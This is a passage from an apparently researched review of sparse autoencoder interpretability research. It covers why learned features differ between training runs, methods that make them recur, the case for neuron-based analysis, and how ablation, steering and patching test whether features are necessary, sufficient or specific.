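If a set of feature directions extends equally along r axes and not at all along the others, its effective rank is r. Gerasimov and colleagues compared sets of equal size and found that the effective rank was 0.80 to 0.81 times the number of dimensions for stable features, 0.65 times for unstable features, and 0.59 times for features that recurred in at most 1% of runs.

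Unstable features occupy a similar region from run to run. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main axes of the unstable directions in one SAE captured the unstable directions in another almost as well as the second SAE's own main axes did. They also trained a linear classifier to separate unstable directions from the rest. It worked about as well on SAEs from other seeds as on the one it was trained on, with an F1 score of up to 0.73 (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect).

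The difference in rank is moderate, though. Out of 768 dimensions, these values correspond to about 450 to 500 for unstable features and about 620 for stable ones. The unstable features are therefore not confined to a few planes like the one in the circle example.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether a shared subspace could produce instability by building synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had unrestricted directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation vector was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 unrestricted features in nearly every run, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. Even so, the subspace that the features learned for the plane occupied together was more similar across seeds than expected by chance.

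Rotation within the plane can't fully explain the 25%, at least under the usual 0.7 threshold. If a second SAE had only four evenly spaced directions in the plane, every direction in the plane would have a match. So the learned features must also differ outside the plane or cover the plane very unevenly.

A further test on the same data suggests that the true features in the plane could be recovered. Gerasimov and colleagues selected vectors on which exactly one unstable feature was active, subtracted the contributions of the other active features, and clustered what remained. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's own directions were. This method requires knowing how many features lie in the plane, so it isn't a practical way to train SAEs. When the researchers put the improved directions into the SAE, held them fixed and retrained the encoder, the explained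 variance did not improve. The reconstruction loss therefore put little pressure on the SAE to learn the true features rather than mixtures of them.

Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that these results show one way instability can arise but do not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

### Splitting, absorption and compound features

Training also determines how finely an SAE divides a concept. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits, split into three in a larger SAE. One was active on letters, one on digits and one on encoded ASCII text. Researchers call this feature splitting and usually study it by comparing SAEs of different sizes.

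Splitting could also make dictionaries of the same size differ. Suppose the data contain 100 equally important concepts, each of which an SAE can represent with one feature or split into two. A dictionary with 120 features has room to split 20 concepts. If two runs choose these 20 at random, they will on average split four of the same concepts and leave 64 of the same concepts whole. They then share 64 + 8 = 72 features, or 60% of the dictionary, even though both represent all 100 concepts. (This assumes that half a concept doesn't count as a match for the whole.)

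In feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some of the inputs where the general one should be active. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a feature for words starting with L alongside one for the token "lion". Suppose the network represents "lion" as (1, 1), where the first axis is "starts with L" and the second is "lion". Coding this with a separate feature for each axis requires both to be active. A single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) can represent it alone, which makes the code sparser. The general feature then stays inactive on "lion", even though the word starts with L. If the absorbed words differ between runs, the features will differ both in direction and in when they are active.

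Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence. Earlier work found that absorption increases when fewer features are active and when training lasts longer, but seed dependence decreases under both conditions. Absorption does increase with dictionary size, as seed dependence usually does. Paulo and Belrose also found no evidence of absorption in their own SAEs, but the available test may not work well on SAEs trained on MLP outputs.

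The experiments of Leask and colleagues suggest that an SAE could learn many alternative sets of features. When they inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, which they call stitching, the features that reduced the error tended to have a similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller SAE. Features with a closer match tended to increase the error, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. Replacing the smaller SAE's matching features with these, instead of adding them, lowered the error on average. By repeatedly adding and replacing features, the researchers moved gradually from a dictionary of 768 features to one of 12,288.

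Some features in the larger SAEs closely resembled several features in the smaller ones, as a "blue square" feature would resemble both "blue" and "square". This led Leask and colleagues to train the second-level SAE that broke down the Einstein feature. It described 49,152 decoder directions using 2,304 parts, with an average of four per direction. When GPT-4o-mini received only descriptions of a feature's parts, it picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% by chance. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary small SAE, and replacing them with those features made the reconstruction only slightly worse.

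If large SAEs combine simpler features into compounds, different runs may form different compounds. This would help explain why larger dictionaries usually share a smaller fraction of their features between runs. This is an inference, because the stitching and second-level experiments compared dictionary sizes, not seeds. The overlap of more than 90% between Leask and colleagues' own GPT-2 SAEs also suggests that SAEs can learn much the same features in every run even when they fail to find canonical units.

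### Concepts that form curved surfaces

In the circle example, no single direction was correct, because the underlying property was a position on a curve. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues argue in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) that many concepts have this form. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found smooth curves or surfaces, called manifolds, for temperatures, colours, ages and days of the week. Moving an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" tokens to the centre of the "Thursday" tokens also changed the model's output gradually, so the shape has some effect on the output.

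They replace the usual sum of directions with a sum of points on manifolds:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(mᵢ)

Here mᵢ is a position on manifold i, such as a particular temperature, and fᵢ turns it into a vector. Only a few manifolds contribute to any one input. If every manifold is a straight ray from the origin, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis.

An SAE can represent a manifold in two main ways. It can use a small, fixed group of features that together span the space containing the manifold, as the four directions did for the circle. Or it can tile the manifold with many local features, each active on one patch. With eight tiles, each covering 45 degrees of the circle, a single active feature would leave an average squared error of about 5%. Rotating the tiles would not change the error.

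Bhalla and colleagues found that real SAEs fall in between, a state they call dilution. They tested five SAE designs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the number of features needed to reconstruct each manifold was well over the number of dimensions it occupied. On the manifold for calendar years, some features responded to the final digit, so they were active once every ten years, and others carried information about the decade. In synthetic data, allowing more active features moved the SAE from fragmented codes to compact capture, and then to dilution as redundant features became active. This could help explain why a larger k makes features less stable, since redundancy increases the number of feature combinations a run could settle on.

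One paper proposes that features depend on the seed because different runs can settle on different but equivalent sets of axes or tiles. Its main experiments vary the SAE design, size and sparsity but not the seed, so the proposal remains largely untested. Simple curves also can't account for the low overlap that other researchers measured. If two runs each tile a circle with eight features, every feature has a neighbour in the other run with a similarity of at least 0.92, even when the two share only half of their active points. A 0.7 threshold would count all of these features as recurring. A manifold would have to bend through more dimensions to produce features with no match.

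Their work gives a reason to compare groups of features as well as individual ones. Cosine similarity between decoder directions failed to group the features for the same manifold, because features for different patches of a manifold can point in very different directions. Grouping features by which ones tend to be active together, and which tend not to be, worked much better. Two runs might therefore represent the same manifold in ways that one-to-one matching would miss.

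### Which causes fit the measurements

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of unstable features stopped falling as training continued, so too little training explains only part of the instability. The different sets of features that runs settle on may still differ in quality, because a run can stay stuck in a poor local optimum however long it trains.

SAEs with lower reconstruction error can agree less between runs. In the GPT-2 comparisons, raising k and replacing L1 with TopK both lowered the error but made features less stable. The multi-step encoder that Nelson and colleagues tested on Pythia also had lower error and less repeatable dictionaries. If runs disagreed mainly because they failed to fit the activations, SAEs with lower error should agree more. These comparisons change more than the error, so they can't isolate the cause, but together they favour the view that different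 dictionaries can reach almost the same loss.

Unstable features also tend to activate rarely, which supports the same explanation. Errors on rare features add little to the average loss, so different ways of representing rare patterns may give nearly the same loss. Stability also depends on structure in the activations, since the same SAE training gave mostly unstable features on a GPT-2 with random weights. Local optima alone can't explain the difference between the random and trained networks, which must come from what the trained network has learned.

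Of the specific explanations, basis ambiguity has the most direct evidence, because unstable features from different seeds occupy similar subspaces. Splitting and compound features are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from comparisons between dictionary sizes. The evidence for absorption as a main cause is weaker, since two of the three trends contradict it.

A shortage of features in the dictionary could also contribute, since each run might learn a different selection of the available concepts. Song and colleagues found less agreement between runs on synthetic data when the dictionary was far too small. In language models, larger dictionaries usually share a smaller fraction of their features between runs, the opposite of what we would expect if a shortage were the main problem. But they also learn rarer features, which are less likely to recur, so this trend doesn't rule out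 a shortage.

Stitching, which means adding features from one seed's SAE to another's, could help separate these explanations. Suppose a researcher adds an orphan, such as the feature for country names in Supreme Court citations, to the SAE that has no match for it. If the reconstruction error falls, the second SAE was probably missing that information. If the error rises, the second SAE probably already represented it with other features.

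## Training methods that make features recur

If several dictionaries reconstruct a network's activations about equally well, the seed determines which one a run learns. Researchers have tried to make features recur across runs by restricting the dictionaries an SAE may learn, by changing the loss function so that fewer dictionaries have nearly equal loss, and by combining features from several runs.

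### Tying directions to the data

Fel and colleagues introduced the archetypal SAE in 2025. As Nelson and colleagues describe it, each decoder direction must lie in the convex hull of the data, which means it must be an average of activation vectors with non-negative weights that add up to 1. If the data were only (4, 0) and (0, 2), then (1, 1.5) would qualify, because it is a quarter of the first plus three quarters of the second, but (−1, 1) would not.

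This constraint rules out local optima whose directions point away from anything the network produces, but it doesn't help with basis ambiguity. In the earlier example of a property stored as a circle, every direction in the plane is an activation vector, so the constraint still allows every rotation of the four features.

Fel and colleagues found that the constraint made dictionaries more stable, as measured by the cosine similarity between directions from different runs. Song and colleagues object that it may reduce representational power. A small example shows how this could happen and why the gain in stability is hard to interpret. Suppose every activation vector has the form (10, y), with y between −3 and 3. The feature that sets y has the direction (0, 1), but no average of the activation vectors has that direction. All the permitted directions lie within 17 degrees of (1, 0), so any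 two of them have a cosine similarity of at least 0.83, whatever the SAEs have learned. Subtracting the average activation vector first would solve the problem in this example. In general, though, two constrained SAEs may already be similar before training, especially if both start from the same data points, so their similarity after training should be compared with their similarity before it.

### Giving features an order

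In a Matryoshka SAE, the numbering within each group of features is still arbitrary. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, remove this remaining freedom by treating every feature as its own group. Their ordered SAE computes a TopK code z as usual, keeps only the first ℓ features, and measures the error of the shortened reconstruction. The loss averages this error over different values of ℓ:

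loss = average over ℓ of ‖x − (z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_ℓ d_ℓ)‖²

Feature 1 contributes to all of these reconstructions and feature 4,000 only to the longest, so training tends to put the features that reduce the error most at the front. A feature's index is therefore its approximate rank by how much it reduces the error.

To measure whether two runs agree on the order, Wang and colleagues match the features one-to-one and compute the rank correlation between the two sets of indices. If feature j in one SAE matches feature μ(j) in the other, and each has K features, the score is

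orderedness = 1 − 6 Σⱼ (j − μ(j))² / (K(K² − 1))

A score of 1 means every feature has the same index in both SAEs, and random numbering gives an average score of 0. In the earlier three-feature example, the best pairing was 1→2, 2→3, 3→1. The squared index differences add up to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, so the orderedness is 1 − 36/24 = −0.5, even though the matched directions had an average similarity of 0.82.

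Wang and colleagues also state a theorem that if the data have a unique sparse decomposition with no negative strengths, the SAE with the lowest possible loss contains exactly the true features, ordered from most to least frequent. The theorem appears to need a further condition, because a direction that matches no true feature can sometimes give a lower loss. Suppose 60% of inputs are (1, 0), 40% are (0.8, 0.6), and the SAE has two features but may use only one per input. With the true directions, the full dictionary makes no error, but keeping only the first feature loses the second input entirely, for an average error of 0.4. If the one-feature and two-feature dictionaries count equally, the loss is 0.2. A first feature halfway between the two inputs can represent both with an error of 0.1, whichever dictionary is used, so the loss is only 0.1.

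The method nevertheless worked well on synthetic data with 100 true features in 80 dimensions, five of them active at a time, and some features much more frequent than others. Wang and colleagues trained ten SAEs of each design:

| Design | Similarity between runs | Similarity to the true features | Orderedness against the true order | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.026 |
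| Matryoshka, fixed groups | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.034 |
| Matryoshka, random groups | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| Ordered | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.007 |

At an orderedness of 0.73, a feature is still typically about 21 places from its true position, compared with about 41 for random numbering. A feature's index in an ordered SAE therefore narrows the search for its counterpart, but matching is still necessary.

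The last features are rarely included in the shortened reconstructions, so they get little training. To address this, Wang and colleagues froze the features one at a time from the front and continued to train the rest. They were surprised that an SAE with a more restrictive loss had the lowest error, and suspected that this was partly due to the choice of settings. In another test based on Song and colleagues' synthetic data, the ordered SAE's features were about as consistent as those of the other designs and better ordered, but its reconstruction error was higher.

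The gain on language models is smaller. Wang and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 features on Gemma-2-2B, without the freezing procedure. Feature order was more consistent between runs for the ordered SAEs than for the Matryoshka SAEs, but the features themselves were less similar on average across the whole dictionary. Only the early features were more stable, and compared with the Matryoshka design with random groups, this advantage disappeared somewhere between the first 1,024 and the first 2,048 features. Reconstruction was also slightly worse, so the researchers compared checkpoints with similar loss. They saw the same pattern on Pythia-70M with two different text collections. Ordering makes the numbering more meaningful and helps the most important features recur, but it doesn't make the dictionary as a whole more reproducible.

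### Signed strengths and a better encoder

Nelson and colleagues identify three properties of ordinary SAEs that prevent a unique solution, and change the design to address each one. They call the result an identifiable SAE.

Ordinary SAEs don't allow negative strengths, so they often learn a direction and its near-opposite as separate features. This wastes up to half of the dictionary and violates the conditions under which dictionary learning has known guarantees. Nelson and colleagues replace TopK with AbsTopK, a function from Zhu and colleagues (2025) that keeps the k pre-activations furthest from zero, along with their signs. The circle then needs two features instead of four. The two axes can still be rotated freely, so the seed can still affect the result. Signed features also take more work to label. If a feature is active at +5 on text about heat and at −5 on text about cold, one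 description may cover both, but the loss doesn't ensure that the two sides will be related.

The other two problems are that features active on the same input overlap and that the encoder is too simple to find the best code. Nelson and colleagues propose limiting the overlap by enforcing their approximate isometry condition. They also replace the encoder with the multi-step one described earlier, which needs more computation per token.

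Nelson and colleagues report lower reconstruction error and improved stability for two versions of their design. The reduction in error is clearer than the gain in stability. The multi-step encoder reached near-perfect agreement on synthetic data, but on Pythia-160M its matched directions were no more similar across runs (0.80) than those of ordinary TopK (0.81).

### Combining several runs

An older method, Mutual Feature Regularization, proposed by Marks and colleagues in 2024, trains SAEs together and rewards similarity between their features. Song and colleagues criticise it for treating the effect of instability instead of the causes. Joint training also makes similarity between the SAEs harder to use as evidence, since they are no longer independent. A fair test would train two such pairs separately and compare features across pairs.

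Gerasimov and colleagues instead train SAEs independently and select features afterwards. They pool the decoder directions of several SAEs, remove any direction with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one they have already kept, and estimate how often each remaining direction reappears across seeds. They then build a new SAE from the 16,384 directions most likely to reappear and train it briefly.

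In this setting, replacing unstable features with stable ones caused little or no loss in reconstruction quality. The new SAE's explained variance was close to an ordinary SAE's, which was 0.892 in the main GPT-2 experiment. The new SAE was also competitive with an ordinary TopK SAE on a standard set of interpretability tests. SAEs built from the directions least likely to reappear did much worse, even after the same brief training, and SAEs built from randomly selected directions in the pool fell in between.

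In the main experiment, a typical SAE has about 8,500 stable features, which are much the same in every run, and about 6,200 intermediate ones. The intermediate features appear in roughly 60% of runs on average, so there must be some 10,000 of them across many runs. The stable and intermediate features together are more than enough to fill a dictionary without using unstable ones, which helps explain why the pool doesn't run out of good features.

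The main drawback is having to train several SAEs to produce one, although Gerasimov and colleagues found that a modest number was enough. The brief training afterwards also undid some of the selection by moving some features towards directions that recur less often. This suggests that those directions help with reconstruction, so removing every feature that fails to recur could discard useful information.

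Gerasimov and colleagues also mention several related approaches. Gadgil and colleagues (2025) combine the features of separately initialised SAEs without removing duplicates. Chen and colleagues (2025) assign features to groups with set activation frequencies and adjust the encoder biases to maintain those frequencies. Cho and colleagues (2025) train SAEs on text generated by the model itself, because outside text can differ in part from the model's training data. They report better agreement across seeds.

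### Whether consistency should be a requirement

Song and colleagues want researchers to measure consistency routinely and treat it as an essential criterion for SAEs. Their practical case is strong. If features change with every run, researchers can't replicate findings about them and have to label each new SAE's features again. When an SAE is trained on private data, outsiders can't check its labels against the data, but they could at least learn from its consistency whether its features were accidents of one run.

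They also argue that people who use features to steer a model or remove a bias already assume that those features are well defined. This is less convincing, because a team that has found a feature with the desired effect can save the SAE and keep using it, whether or not another run would have found the same feature. Recurrence matters more when the team wants to draw a conclusion about the network.

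A PW-MCC score is informative only to the extent that the runs could have produced different features. Suppose every SAE used the same published set of 16,384 random directions as its fixed decoder. Any two of these SAEs would have a PW-MCC of exactly 1, and their feature indices would match, but the directions would contain no information about the network. Two runs with the same seed and the same data in the same order would also score 1 if the computation were exactly repeatable.

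Song and colleagues can answer that they mean convergence between independent runs, which they regard as necessary for finding a network's true features but not as proof of having found them. Even so, the fixed dictionary is a reason not to use consistency as the only target, because it shows that a method can raise the score by limiting what the data can change. Also requiring good reconstruction would exclude many fixed dictionaries, but it may not exclude them all, because SAEs with partly frozen random weights do fairly well on the usual measures.

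Learned dictionaries can also be consistently wrong. In Wang and colleagues' synthetic experiment, ordinary TopK SAEs had an average similarity of 0.57 to each other but only 0.48 to the true features. If their errors had been independent, two runs should have resembled each other less than they resembled the truth, so they must have made some of the same errors. By contrast, when Song and colleagues gave SAEs twice as many features as the data contained, the learned features resembled the true ones more than they resembled each other across runs. Similarity between runs and similarity to the true features rose together when the dictionary had the right size, but nobody knows the right size for a language model.

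Song and colleagues present their position as a reply to Paulo and Belrose, who regard SAE features as a useful decomposition rather than a universal list. On Paulo and Belrose's view, disagreement between runs need not be a defect. In the circle example, both sets of axes are exact. A training rule that always chose the axes at 0 and 90 degrees would make runs agree by convention, without making either set more correct.

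A convention could still provide much of what Song and colleagues want. Researchers can share labels and avoid repeated work by all using the same published SAE. But if recurrence is supposed to be evidence about the network, the runs have to be independent and the training method must not force them to agree. It is therefore sensible to require researchers to report consistency alongside reconstruction and the constraints used in training, without setting a minimum consistency score for every SAE.

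### Using the network's own neurons

MLP neurons have a shared numbering without an SAE. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron as adding a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. The vector is part of the model's weights, so neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is the same for everyone who downloads the model. The numbering can remain useful even after further training. Shone and Dunlap compared neurons with the same index in fine-tuned and original models and found that fine-tuning reused functions the neurons already had.

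Researchers turned to SAEs because many neurons seemed polysemantic. Several studies from 2026 suggest that they gave up on neurons too early. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAEs provide, and they use these neurons to trace how a model produces its outputs.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, made the strongest claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October 2026. He had co-authored *Zoom In*, which presented the neuron for cats and cars as an example of polysemanticity. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. He argues that most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons branching into related meanings during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy",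 and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy".

According to the Hindustan Times, Cammarata judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL had one main meaning. In 2023, his project at OpenAI had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. The essay's preliminary estimate for Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger model, is that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity, so a neuron with two unrelated poles could count as two successes.

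With 500 neurons, the sampling error on the 70% is only about four percentage points either way. The choice of what counts as one meaning matters much more. Cammarata acknowledges that the share depends on how many weak activations are included and what is regarded as a single thing. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay's definition is too loose, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, and he called the work interesting but "not a significant update". He also worries that understanding part of what a neuron does won't guarantee a complete account, since the neuron could play a different role in combination with others.

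*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, partly answers the objection about definitions by looking at what neurons do in the network. It grouped each neuron's activations by the other components involved and called each group a mode. Most neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, though some were polysemantic. Removing the weakest 92.2% of activations on each pass through the model raised its loss by only 2.9%. Given descriptions of the neurons, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage. However, the non-activating passages were random text, which is easier to tell apart from activating passages than text chosen to resemble them.

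In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) asked the narrower question of how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time. They found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that doesn't do this can still be active on unrelated topics in different inputs. For example, neuron 2,760 adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An SAE might have separate features for computer security and the Bible, but the neuron adds the same thing in both cases.

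Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, and detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Single neurons are often too small a unit, however. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although these generally represented related concepts. Neurons also don't provide natural units for the residual stream, where the axes are arbitrary and where researchers train many of their SAEs. Retraining the language model from a new seed would also renumber its neurons, because their order within an MLP layer is as arbitrary as the order of features in an SAE.

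## How an intervention tests whether a feature is necessary or sufficient

However an SAE is trained, its features are only candidate causal units until someone changes them inside the running network and measures the result. The prompt and the network's weights stay the same, so any difference in the output comes from the edit. The conclusion we can draw about a feature depends on the kind of edit, the comparison run, and the prompts.

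### Ablation, steering and patching

Let zᵢ be the strength of feature i on a token and dᵢ its decoder direction. Ablation subtracts the feature's contribution from the activation vector:

x′ = x − zᵢdᵢ

Steering adds a multiple of the direction, however active the feature already is:

x′ = x + αdᵢ

A variant of steering, known as clamping, fixes the strength at a chosen value c:

x′ = x + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

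Clamping a feature at 0 ablates it. Clamping it at its average strength is mean ablation, which removes the differences between prompts but keeps the usual level. If a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) has strength 5 on x = (3, 4), ablation leaves (0, 0) and clamping at 10 gives (6, 8).

Patching replaces the whole activation vector with another one, such as the SAE's reconstruction or a vector recorded on a different prompt. The later layers then run as usual on the new vector.

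The experimenter must also choose which token positions to edit. Ablation changes nothing where the feature is inactive, because zᵢ is already 0 there, so a test of necessity must use prompts that activate the feature. Steering changes the activations on any prompt.

What an intervention shows also depends on how the output is measured. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) studies how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". The paper uses the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". The average difference on the paper's sentences is about 3.3. This measure detects small effects that don't change the model's top choice and so don't affect accuracy.

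### The error term

An SAE never reconstructs an activation vector perfectly. The difference is the error term,

e = x − x̂

and the later layers may use information in it. Suppose an experimenter sets feature i to zero in the code, decodes the result, and patches it into the network. This removes the feature, but it also removes e. If the model scores 5.0 on the original activations, 4.2 on the plain reconstruction and 4.0 on the reconstruction without the feature, the score has dropped by 1.0 in total, but removing the feature caused only 0.2 of that. With the same method, even ablating an inactive feature would appear to cost 0.8.

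One solution is to add the error back after the edit. If z′ is the edited code and D the matrix of decoder directions, Lamsiyah and colleagues write this as

x′ = b_dec + Dz′ + e = x + D(z′ − z)

The right-hand side shows that only the edited features change. The ablation formula above already keeps the error, because it starts from x and subtracts one term.

The other solution is to drop the error from both runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) patches in the full reconstruction for one run and the reconstruction without the feature for the other, so the two runs differ only in that feature.

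The two solutions can give different results because the network is nonlinear. Suppose a later neuron outputs ReLU(r − 2.5), where r is the sum of 3 from the feature, 2 from other features and 1 from the error. If the error is kept in both runs, removing the feature lowers the output from 3.5 to 0.5, an effect of 3. If the error is dropped from both runs, removing the feature lowers the output from 2.5 to 0, an effect of 2.5. The first result comes closer to describing the original network because its baseline is the original activation.

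Keeping the error can also leave part of the feature behind. In the earlier example of L1 shrinkage, the SAE gave the diagonal feature a strength of 4.5 on (3, 4) instead of the true 5. Subtracting 4.5 times the direction leaves (0.3, 0.4), a tenth of the feature, so the ablation understates the feature's effect.

### Necessity

A feature is necessary for a behaviour on a given set of prompts if removing it eliminates or weakens that behaviour, so necessity is usually a matter of degree.

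Hoang and colleagues tested whether small groups of features in Gemma-2-2B were necessary for specific tasks. In one task, the prompt assigns labels to pairs of trigger words, such as "find" for "produce" and "smell". It then lists several words that include one of these pairs, and the model must give the label. The researchers kept only prompts that the model answered correctly. In a TopK SAE, they selected the nine features that were active on at least 90% of these prompts and met a related condition. Removing these nine at the last token, with the error added back, cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average.

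The effect was much smaller in some other cases. When the model had to find an earlier occurrence of a random word sequence and copy the next word, removing five features of a ReLU SAE left accuracy at 95.7%. These tests remove whole groups of features, so they don't show that each feature in a group is necessary.

Makelov and colleagues apply the same idea to everything an SAE captures at once. They replace each activation with the average activation plus the error term, which removes the part of the reconstruction that varies between prompts. They then compare the result with mean ablation, which removes the error as well. With L for the average logit difference,

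necessity score = 1 − |L(average + error) − L(average)| / |L(original) − L(average)|

Suppose L is 3.2 for the original activations, 0.2 for the average alone, and 1.1 for the average plus the error. The score is then 1 − (1.1 − 0.2)/(3.2 − 0.2) = 0.7. Adding the error to the average restores 30% of the lost performance, so the SAE has missed something the network uses.

### Sufficiency when a feature is turned on

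Researchers use "sufficiency" for two claims. One is that turning on a feature produces a behaviour on prompts where it wouldn't otherwise occur. The other is that a set of features preserves a behaviour when the experimenter removes all the others.

The best-known example of the first claim comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which describes SAEs trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature was active on mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, turning this feature up made the model's replies focus on the bridge. At ten times the feature's highest recorded strength, the model identified itself as the bridge, according to *Scaling Monosemanticity Extracting Interpretable Features from Claude 3 Sonnet*, a web summary of the paper.

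The result is good evidence that a strong push along this direction is enough to make the model talk about the bridge, but weaker evidence about what the feature does at ordinary strengths. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a LessWrong post, accepts that the feature represents the bridge when it is very active. But Anthropic's automated rating labeled a typical text that activates the feature "irrelevant" to the bridge. The feature's name therefore describes its strongest activations, which are also the closest to the strengths used for steering.

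Large steering values also produce activation vectors that the later layers do not normally receive. Suppose a feature's natural maximum is 10, and the rest of the activation vector has length 100 and lies at a right angle to the feature's direction. Clamping the feature at 10 turns the vector by about 6 degrees, while clamping it at 100 turns the vector by 45 degrees and makes it 41% longer.

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) measured how the effect of pushing a feature changes with the size of the push in four language models. For each feature, they used the gradient to calculate the effect of a very small push, and compared it with the effects of larger ones. When the push was scaled to the feature's highest observed strength, the calculation gave the right sign for nearly every feature. At five times that strength, the effect per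 unit of push differed from the calculated value by more than half for most features. Clamping a feature at ten times its maximum is therefore weak evidence of its effect at normal strengths. A better test of the feature's usual role would vary its strength within the range that occurs on ordinary text.

### Sufficiency when only a set of features remains

To test the second kind of sufficiency, an experimenter keeps a set of features C and removes the rest, either by setting them to zero or by replacing them with their averages. The usual score is faithfulness:

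faithfulness(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is a measure of performance such as the logit difference, M is the full model, and ∅ means that all the features have been removed. Suppose the full model scores 4.0, removing every feature leaves 0.5, and keeping only the chosen set gives 3.3. Then

faithfulness = (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8

The chosen set preserves 80% of the performance that depends on the features. Faithfulness can exceed 1, because some of the removed features may have worked against the behaviour. For example, if the chosen set scored 4.7, its faithfulness would be 1.2.

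In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues used faithfulness to test sets of features, called circuits, for subject-verb agreement, where the model must choose "are" over "is" after "the keys". They found that fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. A node is usually one SAE feature at one place in the network, but it can also be an SAE error term. A single error term can contain many kinds of information, so a circuit that includes error terms could score well because of what the SAE failed to decompose. The researchers therefore also measured faithfulness with the error terms removed.

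They also measured completeness, which is the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit. If removing the chosen set from the example lowered the score from 4.0 to 1.2, completeness would be (1.2 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.2. Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better, and *RelP* (2025) notes that an ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. *RelP* also found that its method of ranking features often gave more faithful circuits than an older gradient-based method, so a low faithfulness score may mean that the ranking method missed a good set of features.

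Makelov and colleagues' sufficiency test keeps every active feature and drops only the error:

sufficiency score = L(reconstruction) / L(original)

Unlike faithfulness, this score doesn't subtract a baseline. In the example above, a set that preserved nothing would score 0.5/4.0 = 0.125 instead of 0. Standard ReLU SAEs trained on sentences from the task did well on both necessity and sufficiency, but those trained on general web text did not. Testing the full reconstruction first is useful because, if it fails to preserve the behaviour, a smaller set from the same SAE may fail because of missing information.

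### Redundancy

A network can represent the same information twice. Suppose features A and B each contribute 3 to a later component whose output can't exceed 3. The output is 3 when both features are active, and it stays at 3 if either is removed, because the other is enough. An experimenter who ablated one feature at a time would conclude that neither was necessary, yet removing both reduces the output to 0.

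Redundancy does not affect sufficiency in this way. Turning on A alone gives an output of 3, and so does keeping A and removing everything else. The circuit containing only A therefore has a faithfulness of 1. Its completeness is also 1 instead of the ideal 0, because B preserves the full output when A is removed. A high completeness score can thus reveal a backup that the faithfulness score does not.

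When an experimenter removes the attention heads in GPT-2 Small that normally copy "Mary" to the end of the sentence, other heads, known as backup name movers, begin to do so. Makelov and colleagues edit whole groups of heads at once to get a stronger effect. An experimenter can remove features in groups for the same reason, but the number of possible groups grows quickly. A token with 64 active features has 2,016 pairs.

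The opposite pattern occurs when a later component requires two features, A and B, to be active together. If its output is the smaller of their two activations, removing either feature reduces the output to 0, so both are necessary. Neither is sufficient, because turning on either one has no effect while the other is inactive.

### Specificity

An edit is specific if it changes the predicted behaviour and little else. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measures this as a ratio:

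specificity = change in the target output / average absolute change in the other outputs

If removing a feature lowers the target by 0.60 and moves the other outputs by 0.02 on average, its specificity is the ratio of the two, 30. A ratio near 1 means the edit affected the target about as much as it affected the other outputs on average. The result depends on which other outputs the experimenter measures, so these should include the ones most likely to change by accident. For example, Hoang and colleagues edit the model's information about Paris so that it gives Japan as the country, and check that the continent and language don't change too.

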